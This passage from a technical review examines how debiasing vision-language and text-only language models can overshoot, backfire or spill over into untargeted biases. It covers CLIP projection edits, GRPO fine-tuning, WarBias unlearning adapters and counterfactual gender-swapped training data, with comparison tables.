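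### More debiasing data and reinforcement learning

*FairReason* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B: ordinary fine-tuning, distillation (fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning) and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO reduced bias the most in these tests. It samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score better than the group's average. If all the answers are equally good, there is nothing to reinforce, so GRPO's effect should fade as the model improves.

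They also varied the share of debiasing examples in the training data, with reasoning problems making up the rest. The scores below are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on VLBiasBench, where a higher score means less bias.

| Share of debiasing examples | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| GRPO | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

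Adding more debiasing data almost always reduced bias, though with diminishing returns, and no reversal lasted. But it also weakened reasoning. With distillation, the score on a set of geometry problems fell from 51.0 to 33.7 as the share of debiasing data rose from 0% to 100%.

This is useful evidence about the amount of debiasing data, but it doesn't show how biased either model was before training. The scores at 0% debiasing data differ between the two methods, so they probably come from models trained only on reasoning problems, not the original model. Elsewhere, Pan and colleagues say that GRPO raised the two vision-language models from 0.35 and 0.38 to 0.54, which doesn't match the table.

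### Why model size can't stand in for baseline bias

A developer can't judge the risk of backfire from a model's size. *Melange* (Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet, 2026) tested 23 models on ambiguous questions about two people, such as which of a man and a woman was the secretary. The right answer is always "unknown", and the fairness score is the share of questions a model answers that way. The study asked each question once with a written description of the people and once with a generated picture.

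Every model was less fair with pictures, by 0.291 on average. In Qwen2.5-VL, the drop in fairness was smaller in larger models, falling from 0.252 at 7 billion parameters to 0.129 at 32 billion and 0.098 at 72 billion. InternVL3.5 showed no such trend. Its 38-billion-parameter model had the largest drop of any model, 0.525, while a 30-billion-parameter version that uses only some of its parameters for each word had a drop of 0.132.

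The 38-billion-parameter model also had the second-best score in its family on text-only questions. A developer who checked only those answers would conclude that the model was weakly biased, and might choose a training strength that was wrong for questions with pictures. The models identified the relevant characteristics of the people with 90–95% accuracy, so recognition errors don't explain the loss. When the models did pick a person, they chose the stereotypical one about three-quarters of the time.

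A high score doesn't prove low bias either. Rezaei and colleagues point out that a model may answer "unknown" because it tends to avoid definite answers or doesn't understand the picture. The fairness score that Lan and colleagues use has the same problem.

The debiasing studies also differ on whether larger models are fairer. Lan and colleagues found that larger models were usually fairer than smaller ones of the same family. Girrbach and colleagues found that larger models in the InternVL2 and Bunny families tended to be more biased about occupations. Models of similar size can also differ greatly in bias. LLaVA-1.5-7B had a significant gender gap on 95% of skills and LLaVA-RLHF-7B on only 10%, though both have language models of about 7 billion parameters.

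Whether LLaVA-7B or LLaVA-13B was more biased before fine-tuning depends on the score. LLaVA-13B had much lower MaxSkew on the pictures that Cheng and colleagues generated (0.54 against 1.48), but its MinSkew on SocialCounterfactuals was further from zero (−2.57 against −2.06). Developers therefore need to measure bias on the task they intend to correct, using pictures if the model will be given pictures, before they decide how strongly to train.

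## CLIP without retraining: the same edit raises bias in one setting and lowers it in another

Fine-tuning results are hard to compare because the learning rate, the data and the amount of training all affect the size of the correction. Embedding edits avoid most of this problem because they apply a fixed formula instead of fine-tuning the model, though the size of the correction still varies because the formula uses each model's own vectors. Researchers have applied the same formulas to several CLIP models and sets of pictures, so the results show how much the outcome depends on the model and the test.

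### How the edits work

The simplest edit is orthogonal projection, which removes the gender component from each text vector. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) applied it to CLIP. CLIP vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect.

Suppose the gender prompts point along the first coordinate. Pictures of men have an average vector of (0.40, 0.20), and pictures of women have an average vector of (−0.10, 0.35). The dot product of a query's vector with each of these gives the query's average match score for that gender, and the difference between the two scores is the query's signed bias. Projection sets the first coordinate of the query's vector to zero, and CLIP then rescales the vector to length 1.

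| Query | Vector before | Bias before | Vector after | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | (0.60, 0.80) | +0.18 | (0, 1) | −0.15 |
| Teacher | (0.28, 0.96) | −0.004 | (0, 1) | −0.15 |

Both queries end with a bias of −0.15, because pictures of men and women also differ along the second coordinate, which the edit doesn't touch. The doctor query's bias changes sign but ends slightly smaller in size. The teacher query was almost neutral only because its two coordinates nearly cancelled out, so removing one makes it more biased.

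*BendVLM* (Gerych, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a text vector with no gender component can still be closer to pictures of one gender than the other. In the paper's illustration, removing the gender component by projection only halves the gap for "doctor", from 0.10 to 0.05.

Chuang and colleagues also warn that a few prompts give only a noisy estimate of the gender direction. Their calibrated projection therefore uses pairs of prompts, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", and shrinks the directions in which the two differ. If P₀ is plain projection, the calibrated version multiplies each text vector by

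P₀(I + (λ/n) Σ ddᵀ)⁻¹

where d is the difference between the two vectors in a pair, n is the number of pairs and λ sets the strength (1,000 in their CLIP tests). Later papers call this method Biased-prompts.

CLIP-clip, an older edit, uses labelled photographs to estimate how much each coordinate of the image vectors reveals about gender, then deletes the most revealing coordinates from both image and text vectors. This works well if the bias is concentrated in a few coordinates. But if gender lies along a diagonal such as (0.6, 0.8), deleting the second coordinate leaves part of it behind. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, found that CLIP's bias is spread over a few subspaces. Removing those subspaces and putting back a neutral average improved four fairness measures by an average of 18.5% over the best earlier method.

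### Two models with the same baseline

In *FairerCLIP*, Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti (2024) compared projection with their own method, which fits a new function on top of each frozen encoder to make the encoder's vectors independent of sex or race. They searched FairFace with ten queries such as "a photo of a friendly person". The table gives the average MaxSkew among the top 1,000 pictures, with rises in bold.

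| Method | ViT-B/32, sex | ViT-L/14, sex | ViT-B/32, race | ViT-L/14, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.743 | 0.768 |
| Projection | 0.146 | **0.349** | **0.755** | 0.605 |
| Calibrated projection | 0.102 | 0.200 | 0.638 | 0.461 |
| FairerCLIP | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.408 | 0.428 |

On sex, both models started at 0.206, a split of roughly 61 to 39. Projection improved this to about 58 to 42 in ViT-B/32 but worsened it to about 71 to 29 in ViT-L/14. The shared baseline can't explain the difference. On race, projection helped ViT-L/14 and slightly harmed ViT-B/32, so larger encoders aren't simply more fragile.

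Calibration brought ViT-L/14 back to 0.200 on sex, which suggests that plain projection had left much gender information in its text vectors. We can't tell whether the model overshot, because MaxSkew doesn't show which sex is overrepresented. An average of 0.206 could also come from quite different mixtures of balanced and unbalanced queries in the two models. The table has no error bars, and its figures for the unedited and calibrated models are the same as those Chuang and colleagues had already published, so it isn't an independent replication.

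Another test in *FairerCLIP* fits the idea that debiasing is risky when bias starts low. The model has to recognise high cheekbones in celebrity photographs, and bias is the difference in how often it succeeds for men and for women who have them. The methods in this test train a small classifier or adapter on CLIP's frozen vectors, so they are not edits.

| Method | ResNet-50 gap (points) | ViT-L/14 gap (points) |
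|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| Ordinary classifier | **19.0** | **14.0** |
| Classifier trained on balanced groups, by discarding examples | 4.2 | **7.4** |
| Classifier trained on balanced groups, by repeating examples | 4.1 | **6.6** |
| Contrastive adapter | 1.0 | **6.3** |
| FairerCLIP | 0.02 | 0.005 |

Group balancing and the contrastive adapter both reduced the gap in the ResNet-50 model but more than doubled it in ViT-L/14, which started with half the gap. However, the untrained models were right only about half the time, so their small gaps are weak evidence of fairness. Ordinary training raised accuracy to about 85% and the ViT-L/14 gap to 14 points. With group balancing or the adapter, the gap was roughly half that. So the bias probably came from learning the task, and debiasing removed only part of it.

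Chuang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured how far a model's accuracy on its worst group falls below its average. Plain projection widened this gap on a hair-colour task, from 6.4 to 25.0 points in ResNet-50 and from 14.9 to 15.9 in ViT-L/14. On a bird-recognition task, where the unwanted cue is the background and the gaps were larger to begin with, it narrowed them from 37.7 to 35.4 points in ResNet-50 and from 39.1 to 25.0 in ViT-L/14. The rise to 25.0 points on hair colour may be an error, because ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy, average accuracy and gap after projection on that task are all identical to ViT-L/14's on birds.

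### One model on different pictures

In *BendVLM*, Gerych and colleagues tested plain projection on three collections of faces. Some queries used negative stereotypes, such as "terrorist" and "delinquent", and others asked for celebrities with a certain hair colour. They measured MaxSkew among 500 retrieved pictures and the KL divergence between the mix of people retrieved and the mix in the whole collection. Both scores are zero when the two mixes match. The table shows gender bias before and after projection.

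| Queries and pictures | ViT-B/16, MaxSkew | ViT-B/16, divergence | ViT-L/14, MaxSkew | ViT-L/14, divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes, UTKFace | 0.308 → **0.384** | 0.120 → **0.191** | 0.166 → **0.200** | 0.029 → **0.043** |
| Stereotypes, FairFace | 0.338 → **0.520** | 0.133 → **0.340** | 0.300 → 0.155 | 0.094 → 0.033 |
| Stereotypes, CelebA | 0.749 → 0.284 | 0.436 → 0.106 | 0.702 → 0.291 | 0.335 → 0.059 |
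| Hair colour, CelebA | 0.377 → 0.252 | 0.140 → 0.071 | 0.307 → 0.295 | 0.118 → **0.146** |

Repeating each test on five parts of the collection gave margins of error of 0.01 or less. Most of the changes are far larger than that, but the fall from 0.307 to 0.295 is not.

In that case divergence rose, so the two scores also disagree. This can happen because divergence gives a few very unbalanced queries more weight than MaxSkew does. Suppose two queries each return 60 men and 40 women from a balanced collection. If an edit changes one to 50 men and 50 women and the other to 70 men and 30 women, average MaxSkew falls from 0.182 to 0.168 while average divergence rises from 0.020 to 0.041.

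On FairFace, projection made the smaller model more biased and the larger one less biased, the reverse of its effect on sex bias in *FairerCLIP*. The two studies used different queries and different smaller models (ViT-B/16 here and ViT-B/32 in *FairerCLIP*), but both tested ViT-L/14. Projection made that model much more biased in *FairerCLIP* but halved its MaxSkew here.

On CelebA, projection brought high and low baseline scores to nearly the same level, from 0.749 and 0.377 to 0.284 and 0.252 in ViT-B/16, and from 0.702 and 0.307 to 0.291 and 0.295 in ViT-L/14. Gerych and colleagues also tested FLAVA, where scores fell from 0.832 to 0.566 for stereotype queries but rose from 0.164 to 0.528 for hair-colour queries. Even their method, which adds a second correction based on reference pictures, raised the hair-colour MaxSkew in FLAVA to 0.213, although it reduced divergence.

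The example with two coordinates behaves the same way. Once an edit has removed the gender component from every query, the remaining bias may depend more on the pictures than on where the query started. This would resemble the common endpoint in Howard and colleagues' results, except that here FLAVA's endpoint is about twice as high as CLIP's. The pattern is only suggestive, because there are just two sets of queries per model.

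### Four CLIP models and two edits

Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, tested Biased-prompts and CLIP-clip on four CLIP models, including ViT-H/14, which is larger than any model in the studies above. They used FairFace and UTKFace, which contain cropped faces, and FACET, which contains full-body photographs. CLIP-clip needs labelled pictures, so they fitted it once on FairFace and once on UTKFace. Han, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, repeat the figures for the two smaller models to compare them with their own method, which decides for each query whether to debias.

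The table gives MaxSkew for gender, with each collection's results in order of baseline.

| Pictures | Model | Before | Biased-prompts | CLIP-clip, fitted on FairFace | CLIP-clip, fitted on UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | ViT-B/32 | 0.066 | **0.089** | 0.061 | **0.098** |
| UTKFace | ViT-L/14 | 0.066 | **0.113** | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| UTKFace | ViT-B/16 | 0.114 | **0.179** | 0.083 | 0.070 |
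| UTKFace | ViT-H/14 | 0.127 | 0.110 | 0.087 | 0.075 |
| FairFace | ViT-B/32 | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.107 | **0.253** |
| FairFace | ViT-L/14 | 0.185 | **0.191** | 0.119 | 0.097 |
| FairFace | ViT-H/14 | 0.193 | 0.172 | 0.139 | 0.135 |
| FairFace | ViT-B/16 | 0.218 | 0.161 | 0.103 | 0.133 |
| FACET | ViT-B/16 | 0.478 | 0.460 | 0.478 | 0.459 |
| FACET | ViT-H/14 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.465 | 0.450 |
| FACET | ViT-B/32 | 0.485 | 0.417 | **0.492** | **0.500** |
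| FACET | ViT-L/14 | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.482 | 0.465 |

The Biased-prompts column provides some of the better evidence that a low baseline matters. Bias rose in four of the six tests with the lowest baselines and in none of the other six. The same pattern appears within a single model. ViT-B/32's bias rose on UTKFace, where it started at 0.066, and fell on FairFace and FACET.

But the rise in ViT-B/32 is small. If the fair share is one half, the over-represented gender goes from about 534 of the top 1,000 pictures to 547. The study gives no error bars. The three lowest baselines also all come from UTKFace, so the cause could be the pictures rather than the low baselines. In *BendVLM*, plain projection raised gender bias on UTKFace from a baseline as high as 0.308, but lowered it on FairFace from 0.300.

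CLIP-clip's effect on bias doesn't follow the baseline. It raised bias in four cases, all with ViT-B/32, at baselines from 0.066 to 0.485. The largest rise, from 0.138 to 0.253, came from fitting the edit on UTKFace and testing it on FairFace. Fitting it on FairFace instead lowered the same score to 0.107. ViT-L/14 had the same UTKFace baseline as ViT-B/32, 0.066, and CLIP-clip reduced its bias whichever dataset the edit was fitted on.

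The pattern for Biased-prompts also does not hold for other attributes. On UTKFace and FairFace, the edit raised age bias in both ViT-B models, where baselines ranged from 0.412 to 0.657, but lowered it in ViT-L/14, where baselines were 0.619 and 0.672. For race, Han and colleagues report that the edit cut bias in ViT-B/32 from 0.698 to 0.317 on UTKFace but raised it from 0.568 to 0.595 on FairFace. CLIP-clip raised racial bias in both ViT-B models on both collections, even though all the baselines were above 0.5 and the method was tested on the same collection used to fit it.

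The same edit can raise or lower bias even with the same model and collection of faces. Zhang and colleagues found that calibrated projection reduced gender MaxSkew in ViT-B/16 on FairFace from 0.218 to 0.161. In *BendVLM*, it increased MaxSkew from 0.338 to 0.606. The two teams used different queries and looked at different numbers of results, and they may have set up the edit slightly differently.

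### What "over-debiasing" means

Zhang and colleagues say that Biased-prompts and CLIP-clip cause "over-debiasing", which refers to damage to CLIP's ability to match images with text rather than to overshoot. For example, Biased-prompts lowered the accuracy of ViT-B/32 on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, from 63.4% to 60.4%.

They attribute the damage to changing images and text by different amounts, which leaves the two misaligned. Biased-prompts edits only the text. CLIP-clip edits both, but uses only images to choose which coordinates to delete. When Zhang and colleagues tested the two encoders separately, the image encoder linked men with careers, while the significant biases in the text encoder concerned science and race. The coordinates CLIP-clip deletes because they carry bias in images may therefore hold useful information in text.

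A debiasing edit that preserves more accuracy can still increase bias. Fitting CLIP-clip on FairFace lowered ViT-B/32's ImageNet accuracy by almost four points and reduced its gender bias on FairFace. Fitting it on UTKFace lowered accuracy by only about one point but nearly doubled that bias, so a developer who compared only accuracy would have chosen the UTKFace version.

Their own method trains a small module to estimate the biased part of both image and text vectors and subtract it. It lowered 23 of 24 gender scores. The exception, ViT-L/14 on UTKFace, had one of the two lowest baselines and rose only from 0.066 to 0.069.

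### Biases the edit did not target

An edit that removes the intended bias can still strengthen others. Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Wring Out the Bias*, trace this to the way CLIP compares vectors. Let v be a query's vector and Pv the part that projection removes. For two groups that the edit did not target, such as two races:

bias after = (|v| ÷ |v − Pv|) × bias before + an overlap term

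Removing part of a vector makes it shorter, so the fraction is greater than 1. The overlap term is zero if the removed part is unrelated to the other groups; otherwise it can raise or lower the bias. If v has length 1 and the removed part has length 0.6, the rest has length 0.8, and unrelated biases grow by 25%. If the removed part has length 0.28, they grow by 4%.

Even a nearly neutral query can have large side effects, because plain projection removes more than bias. "A photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman" have a lot in common, and projection removes that too. Chuang and colleagues found that one hair-colour prompt had a similarity of 0.77 with prompts for men and 0.85 with prompts for women. The prompt leans towards women by only 0.08, but projection removes a part at least 0.85 long. The remainder is at most 0.53 long, so unrelated biases would grow by a factor of about 1.9 or more.

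In an image search, the rescaling alone doesn't change the order of the results, because it multiplies every picture's score by the same number. The order changes because it now depends only on the remaining components. In one example from *Wring Out the Bias*, a query for dogs favours indoor pictures, and labradors over pit bulls. Removing the background component ends the preference for indoor pictures but strengthens the preference for labradors.

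*BendVLM* had already found this effect with people. After projection for gender, racial MaxSkew in hair-colour searches on FairFace rose from 0.606 to 0.826, and divergence rose from 0.155 to 0.211. (The paper swaps the headings for these two measures, which is clear because this kind of divergence can't be larger than MaxSkew.) Without projection, using only the correction based on reference pictures, racial MaxSkew hardly changed, at 0.594.

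WRING, the alternative in *Wring Out the Bias*, rotates the vector instead of shortening it. It replaces the part that projection would remove with one of equal length that is equally similar to every targeted group, so unrelated biases should stay the same. Across three CLIP models, rotation changed untargeted biases much less than projection did. Gerych and colleagues note that projection didn't always increase these biases, but its effects were less predictable.

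They also edited CLIP for gender and then measured how unequal its accuracy was across several kinds of groups in CelebA. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

| Method | Gender (targeted) | Age | Skin tone | Nose shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Projection | 11.9 | **5.1** | **6.4** | **7.3** |
| WRING | 9.2 | **4.1** | **8.9** | **5.2** |
| FairerCLIP | 11.7 | **13.5** | **12.8** | **13.5** |

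All three methods narrowed the gender gap and widened every other gap, so a developer who checked only gender would have counted them as successes. WRING widened the skin-tone gap more than projection did, perhaps because skin tone and gender are more related in CLIP's vectors than the theory assumes. The age gap was the smallest before the edit and grew by the largest factor, from 1.6 points to 13.5 with FairerCLIP.

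## Text-only language models: fine-tuning that reverses a stereotype

Researchers who test text-only language models often measure the direction of a bias as well as its size, which reveals overshoot that MaxSkew would hide. The results also matter for generative vision-language models, because each contains a language model, which is often the only part that debiasing changes.

Some results may not carry over to vision-language models. A text model that completes "The engineer is a" has to guess the person's gender, whereas a picture usually shows it. Most tests of generative vision-language models also require answers to questions, while many text tests compare the probabilities of whole sentences. In the largest experiment below, fine-tuning had very different effects on scores from these two kinds of test.

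### WarBias: 48 attempts at unlearning

WarBias, the benchmark by Makovska and colleagues, has 1,007 Ukrainian items about veterans and internally displaced people (people who had to leave home but remain in their own country), and the same number in machine-translated English. One stereotype is "Veterans are unreliable employees", and its counter-stereotype is "Veterans can be reliable and responsible employees".

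The counter-stereotype is longer in 84% of the items, and longer sentences tend to have lower probabilities. The researchers therefore compare each sentence x with a copy, x′, that has "people" in place of "veterans" or "displaced people":

δ(x) = log p(x) − log p(x′)

The stereotype score is the percentage of items for which δ is higher for the stereotype than for the counter-stereotype. Without the adjustment in δ, the same models score between 78 and 94 on total probability, and between 15 and 63 on average probability per token (a word or piece of a word). So whether a model counts as weakly biased depends on the scoring method.

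They tested Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and three Ukrainian versions of Gemma 3 (Lapa-12B, MamayLM-12B and MamayLM-27B). Gemma 3 can also process images, but this experiment used only text. For each model, language and target group, they trained two LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights). One used BiasUnlearn, Liu and colleagues' method, which is meant to reduce bias without reversing it. The other used WGA+KL, which lowers the probability of the stereotypes. Both methods include a penalty that keeps the model's predictions on unrelated sentences close to the original. They used the same learning rate and LoRA settings for all 48 adapters, however biased the model was initially.

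The stereotype score on held-out items fell in 46 of the 48 cases, and the fall was statistically significant in 35. But a lower score is an improvement only if it is closer to 50. In 35 cases (not the same 35), the score ended further from 50 than it began. These cases started about 8 points from 50 on average, while the 13 that ended closer started about 17 points away.

The 35 cases include two kinds of failure. In 21, the model initially preferred stereotypes and training pushed its score too far past 50. In the other 14, it already preferred counter-stereotypes and training strengthened that preference. Makovska and colleagues write that most of the Ukrainian adapters overshot balance and ended at 20 to 35. In their detailed results, 18 of the 24 Ukrainian adapters ended below 50, but 8 of those had started there, so only 10 overshot.

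The next table covers the models that started above 50, in order of baseline. Bold marks scores that ended further from 50.

| Model | Language and group | Before | BiasUnlearn | WGA+KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | English, displaced people | 50 | **37** | **41** |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English, veterans | 51 | **23** | **38** |
| Lapa-12B | Ukrainian, veterans | 52 | **19** | **43** |
| MamayLM-27B | Ukrainian, displaced people | 54 | **16** | **37** |
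| Lapa-12B | English, displaced people | 56 | **30** | **39** |
| Qwen3-8B | English, veterans | 56 | 53 | 53 |
| MamayLM-27B | English, displaced people | 57 | **34** | **30** |
| MamayLM-27B | Ukrainian, veterans | 58 | **21** | **28** |
| MamayLM-12B | English, displaced people | 59 | **40** | **40** |
| MamayLM-27B | English, veterans | 60 | **26** | 46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English, displaced people | 61 | **25** | **36** |
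| MamayLM-12B | Ukrainian, displaced people | 66 | **24** | 58 |
| MamayLM-12B | Ukrainian, veterans | 69 | **23** | 35 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ukrainian, displaced people | 69 | 67 | 64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ukrainian, displaced people | 76 | 74 | 70 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ukrainian, veterans | 78 | 27 | 58 |

Training backfired in 19 of the 22 cases with baselines of 61 or less, but in only 2 of the 10 with baselines of 66 or more. The size of the correction hardly depended on the baseline. BiasUnlearn lowered the score by an average of 26 points in the first group and 29 in the second, and WGA+KL lowered it by 17 and 15. A constant correction would make weakly biased models more vulnerable, and these nearly constant averages are the clearest evidence so far for that explanation.

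The two MamayLM models are a good comparison because they belong to the same family. In Ukrainian, BiasUnlearn lowered the smaller model's scores by 43 and 46 points and the larger model's by 38 and 37. But the larger model had started closer to 50, so its bias, measured as distance from 50, grew by 29 and 22 points, compared with 10 and 8 for the smaller model. A stronger response to training therefore can't explain MamayLM-27B's result, though it could explain that of LLaVA-1.5-13B, which was also both the largest and the least biased model in its experiment.

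Averages hide large differences between cases. BiasUnlearn moved Gemma-3-12B's score by 51 points on Ukrainian sentences about veterans but by less than 2 on Ukrainian sentences about displaced people. Qwen3-8B's score did not move by more than 9 points in any test, which is probably why it stayed above 50 after starting at a baseline of 56.

The scores are also noisy. The held-out items for each group come from only seven equally weighted sets of related claims, so a single set can change a score by up to 14 points. Gemma's baseline score for Ukrainian veterans is 78 on these items but 65 on the full collection. Makovska and colleagues trained each adapter only once.

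In the models that started below 50, 14 of the 16 adapters increased bias. BiasUnlearn lowered these scores by 12 points on average and WGA+KL by 3, so the effect seems to weaken as the score falls, but not soon enough to stop at 50. With BiasUnlearn, for example, Lapa-12B's score on Ukrainian sentences about displaced people fell from a nearly balanced 47.5 to 26.9, which a developer looking only for a lower stereotype score would have counted as a success.

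The reversal barely appeared when the researchers tested the models with questions. Each question described two people, one of them a veteran or a displaced person, and the model had to choose which of them had done something, without enough information to tell. The share of stereotypical choices changed by less than six points in every case. For MamayLM-12B and Ukrainian veterans, BiasUnlearn lowered the sentence score by 46 points, yet stereotypical choices rose from 39.3% to 40.6%. If vision-language models behave the same way, a question-only test could miss a reversal that appears in captions.

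### Training text that replaced men with women

*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* changed the training text rather than the training objective. The original text had 592,243 male words and 235,461 female ones. The paper removed the most strongly stereotyped sentences, then replaced male words with female ones in many others ("the engineer said he" became "the engineer said she"). A simple version of the method changed about 190,000 sentences, while a version that checked grammar and facts changed about 80,000.

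Swapping about 178,000 words would have balanced the collection. The simple version changed more sentences than that, each with at least one word to swap, so it probably left more women than men in the text, which would mean the overshoot began in the data.

The researchers fine-tuned three models with LoRA for ten passes through the text and had them complete sentences such as "The nurse is a" and "The engineer is a". The sentences covered ten jobs stereotypically associated with men and ten with women, with 100 completions for each. The bias score is the distance between the female share of gendered words and one half, and the researchers also report which gender's words appear more often. The table converts their scores to the percentage of female words, first for male-stereotyped jobs and then for female-stereotyped ones.

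| Training text | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36 / 78 | 25 / 73 | 21 / 71 |
| Unchanged text | 29 / 85 | 19 / 72 | 20 / 60 |
| Careful swaps | 65 / 95 | 51 / 87 | 47 / 74 |
| Simple swaps | 85 / 98 | 59 / 88 | 64 / 85 |

On male-stereotyped jobs, the careful version raised the female share by 29 points in Qwen and by 26 in each Llama model. The two Llama models had started 25 and 29 points below 50%, so this brought them close to balance, with the larger one still slightly on the male side. Qwen had started only 14 points below, so it ended about 15 points above.

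The simple version shifted the models further, and all three overshot 50%. The two Llama models still ended closer to 50% than they began, but Qwen ended 35 points away, more than twice its original distance of 14. Qwen also shifted the most, by 49 points, compared with 34 and 43 for the Llama models. Even a 34-point shift would have made Qwen more biased, because it would have ended 20 points from 50% on the other side.

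The researchers suggest that smaller models are more likely to over-correct. Qwen was the smallest, but with the simple version the larger Llama moved further past balance than the smaller one, so the difference may have more to do with Qwen's baseline or architecture than with its size. If every completion contained one gendered word, the sampling error on each percentage would be at most about 1.6 points, far less than the main changes. But the researchers used only one random seed, and another training run might change the results by more than 1.6 points.

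On female-stereotyped jobs, both versions made all three models more biased. The completions were already mostly female and became more so, so this isn't overshoot, although the researchers call it over-correction too. The swaps only turned men into women, which reduces bias for engineers but increases it for nurses. In the larger Llama, training on unchanged text had reduced this bias from 71% to 60%, and the swaps more than undid that improvement.

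The fine-tuned models were also tested on standard benchmarks, including CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model favours a stereotypical sentence over an anti-stereotypical one. A score of 50% is balanced. Qwen had the lowest baseline, 52.5%, and rose to 53.8% with careful swaps and 56.6% with simple ones. Both Llama models fell slightly from about 64%. The scores are multiples of 1/320, so Qwen's larger rise amounts to 13 sentence pairs. Overshoot can't explain that rise, because it was towards the stereotype.

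The simple version raised Qwen's bias score from 0.012 to 0.080 on BBQ, a question-answering test, while both Llama models improved from 0.112. Two other tests don't fit the pattern, because a Llama model had the lowest baseline on each and still improved. The tests are RedditBias, which compares how predictable sentences about different groups are to a model, and HONEST, which counts hurtful completions.

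### A strongly biased model that got worse

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, found the opposite relationship with baseline bias. They asked models to rate from 1 to 10 how important God is in their life, answering as someone of a given country, sex, age and education. They repeated the question 100 times for each of 63 such personas and compared the answers with those of real people in the World Values Survey.

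Their score is a normalised Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the human ones:

W = (1/9) × Σ |H(k) − M(k)|, for k from 1 to 9

Here H(k) is the share of people who answered k or lower, and M(k) is the share of the model's answers that are k or lower. If everyone in a group answered 10 and the model always answered 8, W would be 2/9, or 0.22. A score of 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible. The target is the real distribution of opinion, not an even split between groups. The score doesn't show whether the model's answers are too high or too low.

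The researchers fine-tuned two models with LoRA, each on its own five worst personas. They used survey questions unrelated to religion, so an improvement on the religious question would show that the training had carried over.

| Model | Target personas | Before | After | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | five American | 0.32 to 0.37 | 0.28 to 0.29 | −16.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | five Chinese | 0.53 to 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.72 | +13.9% |

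All five of Bielik's targets improved, and the change was significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.002). Four of Qwen's five got worse, but with only five personas the rise in bias was not significant (p = 0.094). Qwen was much more biased than Bielik before training, so a low baseline can't explain why it got worse.

Overshoot doesn't seem to be the reason either. Chinese respondents gave an average answer of 2.8, while Qwen usually answered 7 or 8 when simulating them. In the example that Czolgowski and Iyasele plot, training moved its answers even higher. They suggest that Qwen was too small to learn from the data, or that its earlier training made it hard to change. But training did change its answers, in the wrong direction. Most of its American personas improved, which could also have happened if training had raised its answers for everyone. The two models differed in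 size, nationality of the target personas and earlier training, so we can't tell from comparing them which of these mattered.

### Spillover to other groups and other biases

Fine-tuning Bielik on American answers made it more accurate for American personas but less accurate for Chinese ones. The average score for Chinese personas worsened from 0.173, the best of any group, to 0.250. Of the 23 Chinese personas, 20 became less accurate, and the average rise per persona was 50%. Slovak personas, which had started at 0.249, mostly improved. Bielik's five worst personas were all American before training and all Chinese people aged 50 or over afterwards. This is probably because training raised Bielik's answers for every group, which brought them closer to those of Slovaks and Americans but further from those of the more secular Chinese.

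This could be overshoot as well as spillover. Bielik's answers for Chinese personas clustered at 1 and 2, slightly below the real average, so a small upward shift might have improved them before a larger one made them worse. Average scores for the two countries don't show whether this happened. The average across all 58 personas outside the target group doesn't even show the problem, since it rose by a nonsignificant 0.019.

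Spillover can also affect other kinds of bias. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* found this in 160 experiments that targeted gender, race, religion or profession. Two of the four methods it tested remove a bias direction from the model's internal vectors, much like projection in CLIP. Another adds an instruction to the prompt. The fourth, BiasEdit, is the closest to fine-tuning because it trains small networks to rewrite some of the model's weights.

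They judged success by a score that multiplies language ability by closeness to a stereotype score of 50. This combined score improved significantly for the targeted bias in 20.6% of the experiments, but targeting profession lowered the score for profession by an average of 3.16 points. For biases they had not targeted, the score got significantly worse in 31.5% of 480 checks. Some of these declines may reflect weaker language ability rather than more bias, since the score depends on both.

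The researchers also counted how often each method lowered the stereotype score for its target. BiasEdit did so in 72.5% of experiments, prompting in 45%, and the two projection methods in 42.5% and 35%. This count doesn't distinguish improvement from overshoot, because it includes a fall from 52 to 40 as a success. BiasEdit does train towards equal probabilities for stereotypes and anti-stereotypes, but its effects varied far more than those of the other methods.

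The effects also depended on the model. The stereotype score, averaged over all methods and targets, rose in Gemma-2B, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen2.5-3B. Language ability fell in seven of the ten models, usually more in the smaller ones. The researchers don't relate these differences to baseline bias, so we can't tell from them whether weakly biased models are at greater risk.

The largest harmful and helpful spillovers were both in religion. This may be because religious stereotypes overlap with those about race and gender, but the religion test also has only 78 items, compared with 976 for race. One changed answer moves its stereotype score by 1.3 points, so chance could explain some of the swings.

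### Overshoot, wrong direction or spillover

| What happened | Cases | Baseline bias |
|---|---|---|
| Overshoot, no less biased than before | 21 WarBias adapters | within 11 points of balance in 19 cases, 16 to 19 points away in two |
| | Qwen3-0.6B, male-stereotyped jobs | 14 points from balance |
| Overshoot, but less biased than before | 3 WarBias adapters | 10 to 28 points from balance |
| | both Llama models, male-stereotyped jobs, simple swaps | 25 and 29 points from balance |
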